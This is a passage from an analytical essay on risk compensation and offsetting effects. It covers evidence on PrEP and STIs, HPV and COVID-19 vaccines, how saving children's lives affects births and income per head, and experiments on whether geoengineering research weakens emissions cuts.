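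Mattson, Campbell and colleagues (2008) looked more closely at the behaviour of men in the Kenyan trial in *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya*. Circumcised and uncircumcised men both reported less risky sex as the trial went on. The men knew whether they had been circumcised, so they could have compensated. But they also received repeated counselling, and nobody could yet tell them that circumcision worked.

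Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Unlike circumcision, it can be compared with a placebo. *Preexposure Chemoprophylaxis for HIV Prevention in Men Who Have Sex with Men* (Grant, Lama and colleagues, 2010) made that comparison and found 44% fewer infections in the group taking PrEP. Sexual behaviour was similar in both groups, and condom use rose.

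That result provides little evidence about risk compensation, because the participants didn't know whether they were taking the drug, and people respond to the protection they think they have. In a blinded trial, both groups have the same reasons to feel safe or unsafe, so any change in behaviour should be about the same in both and cancel out in the comparison. The trial therefore measures the drug's effect with behaviour held equal. Finding out what happens when patients know they are taking a drug that works requires an open trial or data from ordinary use.

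PROUD, an open-label trial at English clinics, gave PrEP to some men immediately and to others after a year. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) reported 86% fewer HIV infections in the immediate group. In that group, 21% of men reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% in the delayed group. This looks like risk compensation in a minority of men, but other sexually transmitted infections were not significantly more common in the immediate group, and the 86% reduction already includes the effect of any change in behaviour.

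Sex workers in Senegal can charge more for sex without a condom, so PrEP gives them a financial reason to take more risk. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 500 women in Dakar to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP. Immediate referral raised the share taking it by 34.5 percentage points. It also raised the share who said they had used condoms with all of their last three clients by 11 points (interval 0.8 to 21.2), the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. But the researchers could analyse only 308 of the 500 women, and those on PrEP may have been more inclined to tell an interviewer that they used condoms.

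### PrEP in ordinary use

Clinics that prescribe PrEP often see more STIs afterwards. Traeger (2018), a meta-analysis of 17 open studies of gay and bisexual men and transgender women, found that diagnoses of gonorrhoea, chlamydia and syphilis rose by nearly 25% in the first six months on the drug (aidsmap, *Gay men get less HIV but more STIs after starting PrEP*). A 2024 meta-analysis also found increases in chlamydia and gonorrhoea, but not in syphilis (EATG, *Meta-analysis finds rise in overall STI incidence following PrEP initiation*).

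It is hard to say how much of the rise in STI diagnoses PrEP causes. aidsmap's *PrEP and sexually transmitted infections* points out that diagnoses had been climbing since the 1990s, that men at high risk of STIs are the most likely to seek PrEP, and that people on PrEP get tested more often. Frequent testing finds infections without symptoms that would otherwise go unrecorded.

*HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* (2025) avoids the testing problem. It followed young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles whom researchers tested every six months whether or not they were taking PrEP. While taking it, the men had sex without a condom with about 2.5 more partners per six months, but did not get gonorrhoea or chlamydia more often. One possible reason infections didn't rise is that men on PrEP also had more tests outside the study, and early treatment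 gives an infection less time to spread.

*A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Researchers screened 1,017 men at high risk, most of them PrEP users, every three months. New cases of chlamydia fell by 24% over the study, and new cases of gonorrhoea fell by 26%. PrEP users still had more rectal infections than other men, which could reflect risk compensation or existing differences between men who take PrEP and men who don't.

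The best recent data on women come from Kenyan family planning clinics. In *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections*, Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues (2026) found that 19.2% of women who started PrEP caught chlamydia or gonorrhoea within a year, compared with 18.9% of those who declined it. The adjusted ratio was 1.11, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.61, so a sizeable increase remains possible.

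Women who took PrEP consistently seemed to have fewer infections than those who never took it, and inconsistent users seemed to have more, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it might only mean that women who are careful about taking pills are also careful about their partners. It would still be a concern, because women who skip pills would have the weakest protection and the greatest exposure.

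The behavioural evidence is thinner elsewhere. *HIV Preventive Measures’ Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* (2026), a review covering West and Central Africa, found only a few studies linking PrEP to more sex without condoms. *Tenofovir to Prevent HIV Infection in Western China* (2025), a randomised trial, reported slightly riskier behaviour among men taking the drug. It also cites research in which 30% of PrEP users overestimated PrEP's protection against other STIs, which it does not prevent.

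Whether extra STIs could outweigh PrEP's benefit depends on how bad an STI is compared with HIV. *Five-Year German PrEP cohort reveals high HIV protection and persistent STI burden* recorded no HIV infections during active use and 51.5 STIs per 100 person-years. Suppose PrEP had raised the STI rate by a quarter, accounting for about 10 of those 51.5, and that without it 3 people in 100 would have caught HIV each year (an invented figure). PrEP would then do net harm only if an average STI, which is usually curable, were more than about 0.3 times as bad as lifelong HIV. Few people would consider an STI that bad, although treating more gonorrhoea also encourages antibiotic resistance.

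### Long-acting injections

Injections every few weeks or months remove the problem of skipped pills, but the trials of these drugs are even less informative about risk compensation than the early placebo trials. *Preferences for oral and injectable PrEP among qualitative sub-study participants* describes HPTN 084, a trial in seven African countries in which all 3,224 women received either injectable cabotegravir or active PrEP pills. Every participant had reason to feel protected, so the trial had no unprotected group to compare them with.

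The same gap affects lenacapavir, a newer drug given twice a year. In its 2026 review, Cochrane found no trial that compared lenacapavir with a placebo or with no PrEP. *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (2025) reports efficacy of 100% in a trial of women and 96% in a trial of mostly men, relative to an estimate of how many HIV infections would have occurred without the drug.

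After those trials, participants could continue on lenacapavir knowing what they were taking. MedPage Today's *Long-acting lenacapavir still delivered effective HIV PrEP after a year* (2026) reports one new HIV infection across both year-long extensions. This doesn't rule out riskier behavior. But with 96% protection, exposure to HIV would have to rise 25-fold before infections returned to their old level, so a net increase in HIV infections among people who keep getting the injections is barely conceivable. It remains unclear whether other STIs would increase.

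### Vaccines against HPV and COVID-19

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer, raised fears that girls would take it as permission to have sex. Ontario began offering it to girls of about 13 in 2007. *Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour among adolescent girls* (Smith, Kaufman and colleagues, 2015) used medical records for about 260,000 girls to compare those born just too early for the programme with those born just late enough. Vaccinated girls were 0.96 times as likely as unvaccinated girls to become pregnant or get another sexually transmitted infection in their teens (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.14).

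This is stronger evidence than most PrEP studies provide, because it doesn't rely on self-reported sexual behaviour and birth date is close to random assignment. The result is also unsurprising, since a 13-year-old is unlikely to have been avoiding sex for fear of cervical cancer, and removing part of that risk gives her little reason to act differently.

COVID-19 was different because people were keeping their distance specifically to avoid the disease. *Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance* (Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey experiment in Sweden, run before vaccines were widely available, in which telling people about the coming vaccines made them less willing to keep their distance. This is a perverse form of risk compensation, since people relax before they have any protection.

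But this was a change in stated intentions. *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?* (Wright, Steptoe and colleagues, 2022) followed British adults from October 2020 to March 2021 and matched people vaccinated early with similar people still waiting. It found no clear sign that the vaccinated became less careful. Britain was in lockdown for much of that time, which limited how much anyone could relax, so the result may not apply after restrictions ended.

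### When full backfire is likely

Full backfire is rare in this literature, and the evidence for it is fragile. Cohen and Einav list a handful of earlier studies in which seatbelt laws or seatbelt use were associated with more deaths or more fatal accidents. They found the same pattern in their own data, but it disappeared once they accounted for people buckling up more in dangerous conditions. Partial offset has much better support, particularly for condom use among men on PrEP. None of the HIV trials found that protection led to more HIV.

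Under the formula, exceptions are more likely where protection is weak, because a smaller rise in exposure cancels the benefit. A measure that removes 30% of the harm backfires once exposure rises by more than 43%, while one that removes 86% still reduces harm until exposure reaches about seven times its original level. The risk of backfire is greatest when people believe weak protection is strong, because they act on the protection they think they have.

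Risk compensation also depends on how much people gain from taking extra risk. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay whose running example is an AI developer deciding how capable a system to release, contrasts airliners with NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Flying an airliner recklessly would save passengers a few minutes, so making planes safer leads to little extra recklessness. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, and the essay cites two studies in which compensation among NASCAR drivers appears to be large.

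Danger can also deter people from an activity altogether. According to the essay, if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of crashes by making people willing to fly, while later ones made each flight far safer. A study of existing users would miss that increase because it leaves out people who take up the activity once it seems safe enough.

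## What saving lives does to population and income

Saving a child's life doesn't always add one person to the population, because the parents may later have fewer children. A couple who want three children and lose one may try for another, so a bednet that prevents the death may also prevent a later birth. Trials that count deaths over two or three years miss this response. The change in births is one of a programme's flow-through effects (its later, indirect consequences). People disagree about whether a larger population is a good thing.

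### How deaths affect births

The fullest review of the evidence is Roodman's *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (2014), which GiveWell commissioned. It separates parents' choices from biological effects on fertility. Some parents replace a child who has died. Others have extra children in advance because they expect some to die and want to be sure of support in old age. Cautious parents might have more than one extra child for each death they expect, so in theory lower mortality could prevent more births than deaths.

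The biological response comes mainly from breastfeeding, which suppresses ovulation. A woman whose baby dies stops breastfeeding and can become pregnant again sooner, whether or not she wants to. Protecting the mother's own health, by contrast, increases births. Malaria can cause miscarriages and stillbirths, so women who avoid it carry more pregnancies to term.

Hossain, Phillips and LeGrand (2007) tried to separate these responses using repeated visits to 8,000 women in rural Bangladesh. When a newborn died, the mother's monthly chance of becoming pregnant again was about 60 times higher. When an older child died and she could go on breastfeeding the baby, it was about 6 times higher. But women were also nearly 10 times as likely to become pregnant if they lost a child in the following year. Those deaths can't have caused the pregnancies, so something else, such as poverty, must produce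 both more births and more deaths in the same families.

### Roodman's ratios

Crude comparisons suggest that saving lives shrinks the population. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell by 3.4, while deaths of children under 15 fell by 1.6 per woman, or about two fewer births for each death prevented. Comparing countries in 1990 gives about four fewer births per death prevented. Roodman distrusts both figures because schooling, income and contraception reduce births and deaths together, and because a woman who has fewer children has fewer who can die.

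He put more weight on studies that track which change comes first. In 20 mostly rich countries over the twentieth century, an unexpected fall in the death rate led to a fall in the birth rate 80% as large about a generation later. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where families had only begun to limit births, each newborn's death was followed by 0.37 to 0.52 extra births. In a very poor district of northern Ghana, losing a child made no difference to the odds of having another, although that result comes from an unfinished three-page conference paper.

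Roodman concluded that where families already limit births to about two, each life saved prevents nearly one later birth. In places such as Niger and Mali, where few couples limit births, he thought a half or a third of a birth was more plausible. These are his judgements from a patchy literature, and nobody has measured the ratio directly in either country. In an older Brazilian estimate, which fits his account, the chance that a mother would replace a lost child rose from 0.44 among women with no schooling to 0.98 among those with five or more years.

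The table gives a worked example for 1,000 lives saved. For illustration, the last column assumes that all the saved children reach adulthood, but that one in ten of the children never born would have died before then.

| Births averted per life saved | Births averted | Change in number of people | Change in number of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 0 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| 0.33 | 330 | +670 | +703 |
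| 0.5 | 500 | +500 | +550 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | +100 |
| 2 (the crude trend) | 2,000 | −1,000 | −800 |

The extra adults then have children. If half of the 550 in the third row are women and each raises four children to adulthood, the next generation has 1,100 extra people. If each raises two, it has 550. The long-run effect therefore depends on how quickly birth rates fall in the poorest countries, and child survival is only one of many factors that affect this.

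### Malaria control and births

Studies of malaria control disagree even about whether births rise or fall. Lucas (2013) examined Sri Lanka's eradication campaign of the late 1940s. Before the campaign, the share of children with an enlarged spleen, a sign of repeated malaria, ranged from 1.5% to 68% across the island. By 1960 it was close to zero everywhere. Births rose in the formerly malarial districts soon after spraying began, and the increase was clearest in first births. Malaria does the most damage in a first pregnancy, so this pattern would be expected if births rose because fewer pregnancies were lost.

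Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility*, studied bednet distribution in 35 African countries between 2000 and 2014. They compared regions that started with more malaria to regions that started with less, before and after the nets arrived. The nets reduced a child's chance of dying before age five by 11.5%. They also raised births at first, by enough to add 0.71 children per woman if the increase had lasted throughout her childbearing years, but the effect turned negative after one to three years.

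An increase of 0.71 births per woman would be surprisingly large as a lifetime effect. It implies a starting level of about 5.1 births per woman. If one child in ten was dying before age five, an 11.5% reduction in those deaths would prevent about 0.06 deaths per woman, or one for every twelve extra births. Women may have had the same number of children, but earlier. The extra births were also concentrated among women who had finished primary school, whereas infant deaths fell only among the children of women who hadn't, so it is unlikely that most of the increase was a response to the deaths the nets prevented.

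In Tanzania the estimate has the opposite sign. Kim (2025), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Malaria Eradication in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found that women had 9.4% fewer children in areas that the Roll Back Malaria campaign reached more intensively than in areas it reached less intensively. Kuecken and colleagues (2021) also found fewer births, across 27 African countries. A 9.4% fall is too large to be explained just by parents having fewer lost children to replace. If each prevented death averted no more than one birth, the campaign would have had to save nearly one in ten children born.

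Kim argues that healthier children learn more at school, which encourages parents to have fewer children and educate each of them for longer. Children exposed to the campaign did get about half a year more schooling. If he is right, the ratio for bednets could be well above one, because nets improve children's health as well as preventing deaths. That would mean the programme reduces the population.

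Some of the conflict may come from timing, since Wilde and colleagues also found that births fell after a few years. But the studies all compare places with different levels of malaria, and those places differ in other ways. Even the effect on deaths varies with the method and setting. Cogneau and Rossi (2019), in *Malaria Control and Infant Mortality in Africa*, used surveys from 16 countries and found no evidence that nets improved child survival in cities, or in rural areas with little malaria. Randomised trials show clearly that nets save lives where malaria is common, but there is no equally good evidence on births.

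### The dispute over income

A larger population could reduce income per head if more people have to share the same land, roads and machines, but healthier people may also produce more. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) tested the net effect using the spread of antibiotics, vaccines and the insecticide DDT from the 1940s onwards. Countries where many people had been dying of newly treatable diseases stood to gain the most, so the economists used each country's earlier death rates from those diseases and the dates of the medical breakthroughs to predict its fall in mortality. This let them isolate the rise in life expectancy that came from global science rather than the country's own growth.

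They found that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased the population by about 1.7% to 2%, total output rose by much less, and income per head did not improve. *A Review of Disease and Development* (2021) returned to their data and found that fertility rates were lower where life expectancy had risen, although the total number of births had grown. So families were having fewer children, but not by enough to stop the population growing. (This is a correlation, and the review doesn't rule out that development drove both trends.)

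Bloom, Canning and Fink replied in 2014 that the income result depends on assuming that a country's health and income in 1940 had no effect on its later growth. The countries with the largest predicted gains in life expectancy were those that had been the sickest. If poor health in 1940 held back growth for decades afterwards, the slow growth would wrongly appear to result from the rise in life expectancy. In a rejoinder, Acemoglu and Johnson used data going back to 1900 to allow for such delayed effects, and still found no sign that longer lives had raised income per head. This problem is general to such studies because the places that started worst improve most when a disease disappears everywhere, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the improvement from that of the starting point.

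Bleakley (2010) reduced that problem by studying malaria campaigns in the United States, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico and comparing, for each birth year, the adult earnings of people born in malarial and non-malarial regions. In Brazil, nationwide DDT spraying began in the mid-1950s. People born in malarial states before 1940 were already grown up by then, and they earned less than people from other states. The gap narrowed steadily for those born over the next twenty years, who had spent more of their childhood protected, and had closed for those born after 1960. Poor regions might have caught up anyway, but there is no particular reason that would have happened on the same schedule.

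The two findings can both be true, as a simple model of production shows. Let N be the number of workers, h the average worker's productive ability, T the stock of land and other resources that can't expand, and a the share of income that goes to those resources. Then, in suitable units,

$$\text{income per head} = \left(\frac{T}{N}\right)^{a} h^{1-a}$$

Suppose a is one third, and a health programme eventually raises h by 3% and N by 6%. The gain in ability adds about 2% to income per head, crowding subtracts about 2%, and the average person is no richer. But a study like Bleakley's would find close to the full 3% gain, because it compares protected people with others in the same economy, and crowding lowers the wages of both groups. A country-level study includes the effect of crowding, but it has far fewer observations, and it is much harder to separate the effect of health from other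 differences between countries.

The diseases also differ, since malaria makes many more children ill than it kills, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson's set included diseases whose main effect was to kill people. Kim built a model of Tanzania's economy that separates the effects of illness and death. In the model, eliminating malaria raises long-run income per head by 6.8%, but preventing the deaths alone, with no improvement in children's learning, lowers it by 0.4%. Ashraf, Lester and Weil (2008) had earlier estimated a total gain of only about 2% for Zambia. Much of the difference comes from how the models treat schooling and family size. When Kim held the number of children per family fixed, the gain within one generation from a 75% effective vaccine fell from 3.9% to 1.85%.

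Crowding could plausibly make a programme that only saves lives slightly bad for average income, but bednets do more than save lives. Even a 0.4% loss would count as backfiring only for someone who cared about average income and gave almost no weight to the children's lives.

### When an averted birth counts as a loss

People who agree on the number of births averted per life saved could still disagree about whether a high number is good. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy about choices that affect who exists and how many people there are, offers several ways to value averted births.

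On a person-affecting view, only the wellbeing of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, matters. If 1,000 saved children each gain 60 years, the benefit is 60,000 years of life, and nobody loses anything by never being conceived. The total view sums wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, so it counts the lost lives of children who are never conceived as a cost. This example again assumes that one in ten children dies young and, for simplicity, that these deaths happen at birth. Each averted birth then removes 54 years of life on average. At half an averted birth per life saved, the loss is 27,000 years and the offset is 0.45. At one averted birth per life saved, the offset is 0.9, and most of the remaining benefit is less illness and grief.

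People who worry about overpopulation reverse that ranking. They think each additional person makes everybody else worse off, so they see saving a life as least problematic where it prevents another birth. They would therefore find Roodman's ratio of nearly one the most reassuring case, although it is the worst on the total view. A donor who counts farmed animals might share their preference, because a larger population eats more meat.

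On the total view, if we count only years of human life, saving lives does net harm once each life saved averts more than about 1.1 births. Roodman thinks ratios above one are rare, but Kim's estimate for Tanzania would be far above the threshold. The sign of the bednet programme's effect on the total view therefore depends on this disputed ratio. On a person-affecting view, the ratio doesn't matter, at least for this part of the account.

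A similar problem affects assessments of family planning. Zionts and Millum (2021), in *How not to count the health benefits of family planning*, criticise two influential models of health spending in poorer countries. One model, from a study group that WHO helps to coordinate, estimated that a package of programmes would prevent 147 million child deaths by 2035, 78 million of them through family planning. Better spacing between births would save some of those 78 million children, but most of the deaths would be prevented only because the children would never be born.

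The models credit contraception with preventing those early deaths, but they don't count the long lives it also prevents as a loss. The second model, from the Disease Control Priorities Network, estimated that meeting 90% of the unmet need for contraception would reduce births by almost 28 million a year and prevent 913,000 newborn and child deaths. About 27 million of the children never born would therefore have survived early childhood.

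Zionts and Millum argue that this method in effect treats birth as bad on balance, because it counts the risk of an early death against each birth and counts nothing in its favour. By the same logic, curing infertility would do harm because some of the resulting babies would die early. They doubt that either research group believes this.

Some philosophers hold that there is a reason not to create a short, painful life but no reason to create a happy one. This asymmetry doesn't justify the method's treatment of an averted newborn death as equal to saving a newborn, because it supports counting only the suffering in a short life, while a saved newborn gains decades of life.

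Counting every averted life as a loss has consequences that are at least as hard to accept. In the second model, contraception prevents 67,000 maternal deaths a year, which on the total view would be a tiny benefit beside 27 million missing lives. Most people would rather give up that way of counting than conclude that contraception is a disaster, and women's right to decide for themselves is a good reason to provide it on any view. But an assessor has to treat averted births the same way for bednets as for contraception, whether as a benefit or a harm.

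### What GiveWell counts, and what remains unknown

GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model for bednets values each death averted and adds the extra income that children earn as adults if they grow up with less malaria, drawing on research such as Bleakley's. It doesn't subtract the births that parents forgo when more children survive, and it leaves out the descendants of those saved and the effects of population growth on other people's incomes and on farmed animals. Leaving out averted births fits a person-affecting view. For a donor who holds the total view, averted births would cancel up to about half of GiveWell's life-saving benefit under Roodman's ratios for the poorest countries, and nearly all of it where families already limit births. That could change which charity such a donor prefers, since a programme that mainly raises incomes doesn't need a similar correction.

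GiveWell wrote when it published Roodman's draft that faster population growth needn't mean lower living standards. The income studies support that claim, but not a confident estimate of the effect in either direction.

Better data could reduce some of this uncertainty. None of the studies in Roodman's review was randomised. He describes an experiment that would help, in which researchers would assign a life-saving vaccine to villages by lottery, then count births as well as deaths. The azithromycin trials already randomised whole communities, so researchers could in principle look for a fertility response there, though only while some villages stay on placebo.

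Observational studies can follow people for longer. When the timing evidence is good, as in Sri Lanka and Brazil, they can show that births or earnings changed when a campaign would have changed them. They can also measure completed family size, but a woman who was 20 when Wilde and colleagues' study period ended in 2014 will be having children until about 2040. No such study can measure what the country's population and average income would have been without the campaign, because nearly every region has had the campaign by the time families are complete. No follow-up can cover the effects on later generations, which is partly why the philosopher Hilary Greaves uses population effects to illustrate complex cluelessness.

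## Experiments on whether geoengineering research weakens emissions cuts

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, which would imitate the effect of a large volcanic eruption.

Spraying would lower temperatures faster and more cheaply than cutting emissions, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. The oceans would keep acidifying, and if the spraying stopped, the warming it had masked would appear, as some warming did when ships switched to cleaner fuel. Some critics therefore oppose even research on it. They fear mitigation deterrence, meaning that people will cut emissions less because another response to warming seems available. This is a form of risk compensation, like drivers speeding up because they wear seatbelts, except that seatbelts are known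 to protect people and nobody knows yet whether solar geoengineering would.

Deterrence could therefore do harm even if the technology never works. Suppose research has a 10% chance of leading to a programme that prevents 0.5°C of warming, an expected benefit of 0.05°C. If the same research weakens emissions cuts enough to add 0.1°C whether or not the programme goes ahead, the added warming is twice the expected benefit (an offset of 2), so the research increases warming on average. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the value of learning that the technology is useless or dangerous.

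### How the prospect could change emissions

Voters who hear that technology can cool the planet may stop supporting costly climate policies. Politicians could also use the research as an excuse for delay, even if voters haven't changed their minds. Fossil-fuel companies could lobby with the same argument. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner predicts that vested interests "will surely exploit" it, though he still supports the research.

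Planners could cut less without being either complacent or dishonest. As SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* (2024) explains, governments use economic models to look for the cheapest way of meeting their climate goals. Let m be the share of expected warming that emissions cuts prevent, and g the share that geoengineering cancels at no cost. A simple model, with invented units, might be

$$\text{total cost} = 50m^2 + 50(1-m-g)^2$$

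where the first term is the cost of the cuts and the second is the damage from the remaining warming. Without geoengineering, the cheapest plan prevents half of the warming, at a total cost of 25. If planners count on geoengineering to cancel 40%, their cheapest plan prevents only 30% through cuts, and the total falls to 9. But if the technology then fails, the total is 29, which is worse than if they had never considered it. In this example the plan still pays on average unless the chance of failure is above 80%, though the calculation ignores acidification and side effects.

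The prospect of geoengineering could also increase support for emissions cuts. People who learn that scientists are seriously considering spraying acid droplets into the stratosphere may conclude that climate change is worse than they thought, or want to cut emissions so that spraying isn't needed.

### Games played for money

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play an online game in groups of three. In each round, players received 100 units of game money and chose how much to invest in mitigation, which reduced everyone's losses from a coming disaster. All groups played the same game for the first five rounds, and average investment was about 48 units. After that, some players could also deploy geoengineering for free if mitigation fell short, and the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group.

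Over the last ten rounds, players with the geoengineering option invested an average of 41.0 in mitigation, compared with 32.6 for those without it. Cooperation usually declines in such games, and the option seems to have slowed the decline, probably because players wanted different amounts of cooling and too much caused damage. By investing in mitigation, a player could reduce both the need for geoengineering and the damage from others' overuse of it. The result needs replication because players changed groups every round and could influence each other, and each version had only four sessions.

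In that game, everyone knew exactly what geoengineering would do. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) describes a game in which it could fail. In the simplest version, four players started with 50 tokens each, and every token a player gave to a common pot protected 1% of everybody's remaining tokens. Any player could also use geoengineering. If it worked, the whole group kept all its remaining tokens, and if it failed, the group lost them all.

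Without geoengineering, players who care only about their own winnings should give 10 tokens each, which protects 40% of what they have left. Gambling on geoengineering then makes sense only if its chance of success is above 40%. If players expect someone to gamble, they have no reason to give anything, since the gamble replaces any protection they bought. The theory therefore predicts no mitigation when the chance of success is 90% or 50%, and no change from 10 tokens each when it is 30% or 10%.

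Real players gave more than in the game without geoengineering, except when the chance of success was 90%. At 90% there was no significant increase, but players didn't abandon mitigation, although the theory predicted they would. So the alarm effect seems to depend on the technology looking dangerous. If research showed that solar geoengineering was fairly safe, much of that effect could disappear, which is a problem for anyone who cites these games as evidence that research is harmless.

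### Surveys, donations and Facebook advertisements

Most other experiments give people a short text and measure what they think or do next. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports a study in which 2,284 Americans each read three texts and earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about them. One group read about solar geoengineering, including its risks, while one comparison group read about ordinary emissions cuts and another about racism. Everybody also read about abortion and gene editing, so that they wouldn't guess the purpose of the study.

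Participants could then donate their earnings to a charity and click on links to real petitions. In the geoengineering group, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.8% of those who had read about racism. A climate petition link was clicked by 15.3% of the geoengineering group and 15.8% of the racism group. Reading about geoengineering also had no significant effect on the amount donated, support for a carbon tax or stated plans to reduce personal emissions.

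Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 percentage points for donating and 6 points for petition clicks. These limits are wide given that only about 15% of people did either: a 5-point fall would mean losing a third of the donors. A 95% confidence interval calculated from their estimates is narrower, but it still allows a fall of nearly a fifth in the number of donors and a quarter in petition clicks. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a collapse in support, but it can't rule out a moderate decline.

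*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,509 Americans. Some read a balanced account of solar geoengineering, some read a message about cutting emissions, some read both and some read neither. Average support for eight climate policies hardly changed. The largest reported estimate was a statistically insignificant rise of 0.05 standard deviations among people who read both messages.

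Their beliefs changed more. People who read about geoengineering became 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology could solve climate change without large emissions cuts. They also became more likely to think that failing to cut emissions now would force the world to use harmful, unproven technologies later. The alarm route predicts these changes, although support for climate policy did not increase significantly.

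In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner ran three tests with real advertisements on the Facebook page of a large American environmental charity in 2018 and 2019, reaching about 340,000 users. In the first, some users saw an advertisement that presented solar geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy, while others saw a similar one about clean technology. The two attracted about the same share of likes for the charity. A more hostile advertisement, which called geoengineering an excuse by "Big Oil", produced differences between liberals and conservatives, but these came mainly from their reactions to the version that didn't mention geoengineering.

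The second test asked people interested in the environment to sign up for the charity's newsletter, and here sign-ups fell. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after seeing an advertisement about cutting emissions, compared with 1.25% when the advertisement presented solar geoengineering as a substitute for cuts and 0.89% when it included a warning not to be distracted by geoengineering. Merk and Wagner call this crowding out in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they report "little to no support" for an effect in either direction.

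Complacency is a poor explanation for the fall in sign-ups, because they were lowest when the advertisement dismissed geoengineering and urged people to cut emissions. The geoengineering advertisements were longer and dealt with a less familiar subject, which may have put people off. In the third test, nearly the same wording didn't significantly reduce likes. Still, the least favourable result came from newsletter sign-ups, which take more effort than clicking "like".

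Harvard's geoengineering research programme, which Wagner co-directed, helped pay for the Facebook study, and another at the University of Chicago gave $5,000 towards the survey by Antoan and colleagues.

### Contrary findings

The main contrary evidence comes from *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019). In its American sample, reading about geoengineering could reduce support for emissions cuts among both conservatives and non-conservatives, depending on how the text described it. Later papers disagree about how general this effect was. Antoan and colleagues say a highly optimistic description reduced support but a more moderate one didn't, while Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo say every description reduced support, by different amounts.

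On either interpretation, the concern is optimistic messages, and lobbyists have no reason to send balanced ones. Experiments with balanced texts are a reasonable guide to how the public responds when scientists explain their research, but not when an oil company advertises it.

Merk and Wagner also cite a 2019 survey in which members of the public showed signs of mitigation deterrence but experts did not. This is mildly reassuring about planners if they think like the surveyed experts.

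Some of the evidence for the alarm effect is also weak. In a German experiment with about 650 people, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found that reading about stratospheric particles made people more willing to pay for carbon offsets. In 2021 an American survey by Cherry and others found that information about solar geoengineering raised support for a carbon tax among people with egalitarian and communitarian views. But Antoan and colleagues point out that the main analyses in both studies adjusted for answers that participants gave after reading the text, which could bias the results if the text changed those answers.

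An earlier claim that information about geoengineering narrows political divisions over climate science has also had mixed support. Skuce (2015) argued in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization* that the experiment behind the claim rested on a false premise. Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering did not make conservatives less sceptical.

Averaging these studies wouldn't help much, because they measure outcomes as different as game tokens and Facebook likes. The larger recent experiments mostly find small average effects, and the direction of the effect seems to depend on whether people find the technology alarming or attractive.

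### Corry's objection and the replies

Antoan and colleagues concluded that worries about deterrence should not discourage research, as long as the public hears realistic messages. Olaf Corry, who studies the international politics of geoengineering, called this "a huge leap" in an online discussion of their paper in October 2025. He argued that public opinion doesn't determine how one policy idea affects another. Elites would probably decide what happens with geoengineering, he said, and they could use research to justify weaker emissions cuts through political, economic and market routes that a survey can't measure. He noted that most Americans already want faster cuts, which suggests that a lack of public support isn't what holds policy back.

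Douglas MacMartin, an engineer who researches solar geoengineering, agreed that surveys are a poor guide to what governments do. But he doubted that people would see spraying as permission to pollute, any more than airbags lead them to run red lights. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering suspected that drivers with airbags do take more risks, which makes the comparison less reassuring than he intended.

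MacMartin also argued on moral grounds that blocking research for fear of deterrence amounts to claiming that rich people won't cut their emissions unless they watch enough poor people die. This is a good reason to be uncomfortable with using ignorance to encourage emissions cuts, but it doesn't make deterrence any less likely.

The climate scientist Mike MacCracken replied that solar and wind are now the cheapest sources of electricity, so he doesn't expect a return to coal or oil. He thinks the greater danger is that people will die while others debate whether to intervene. If clean power is cheaper, lobbyists have less to gain from presenting geoengineering as an alternative. But even without a return to coal, geoengineering research could weaken emissions cuts if it led governments to close existing power stations more slowly or put off the cuts that are still expensive.

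Corry's objection also weakens the case for the alarm effect, because public alarm won't reduce emissions much either if elites ignore it when setting policy.

One experiment did test policymakers' decisions, although ordinary participants played the role. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation* (2022), by Andrews, Delton and Kline, one player decided whether to use geoengineering and the others decided how much to contribute to mitigation. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. Policymakers nevertheless expected contributions to fall, so they held back from using it, even though it would have left everyone better off. However, the game had no lobbyists and its geoengineering had no harmful side effects, so it doesn't test Corry's main point.

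### Precedents in climate policy

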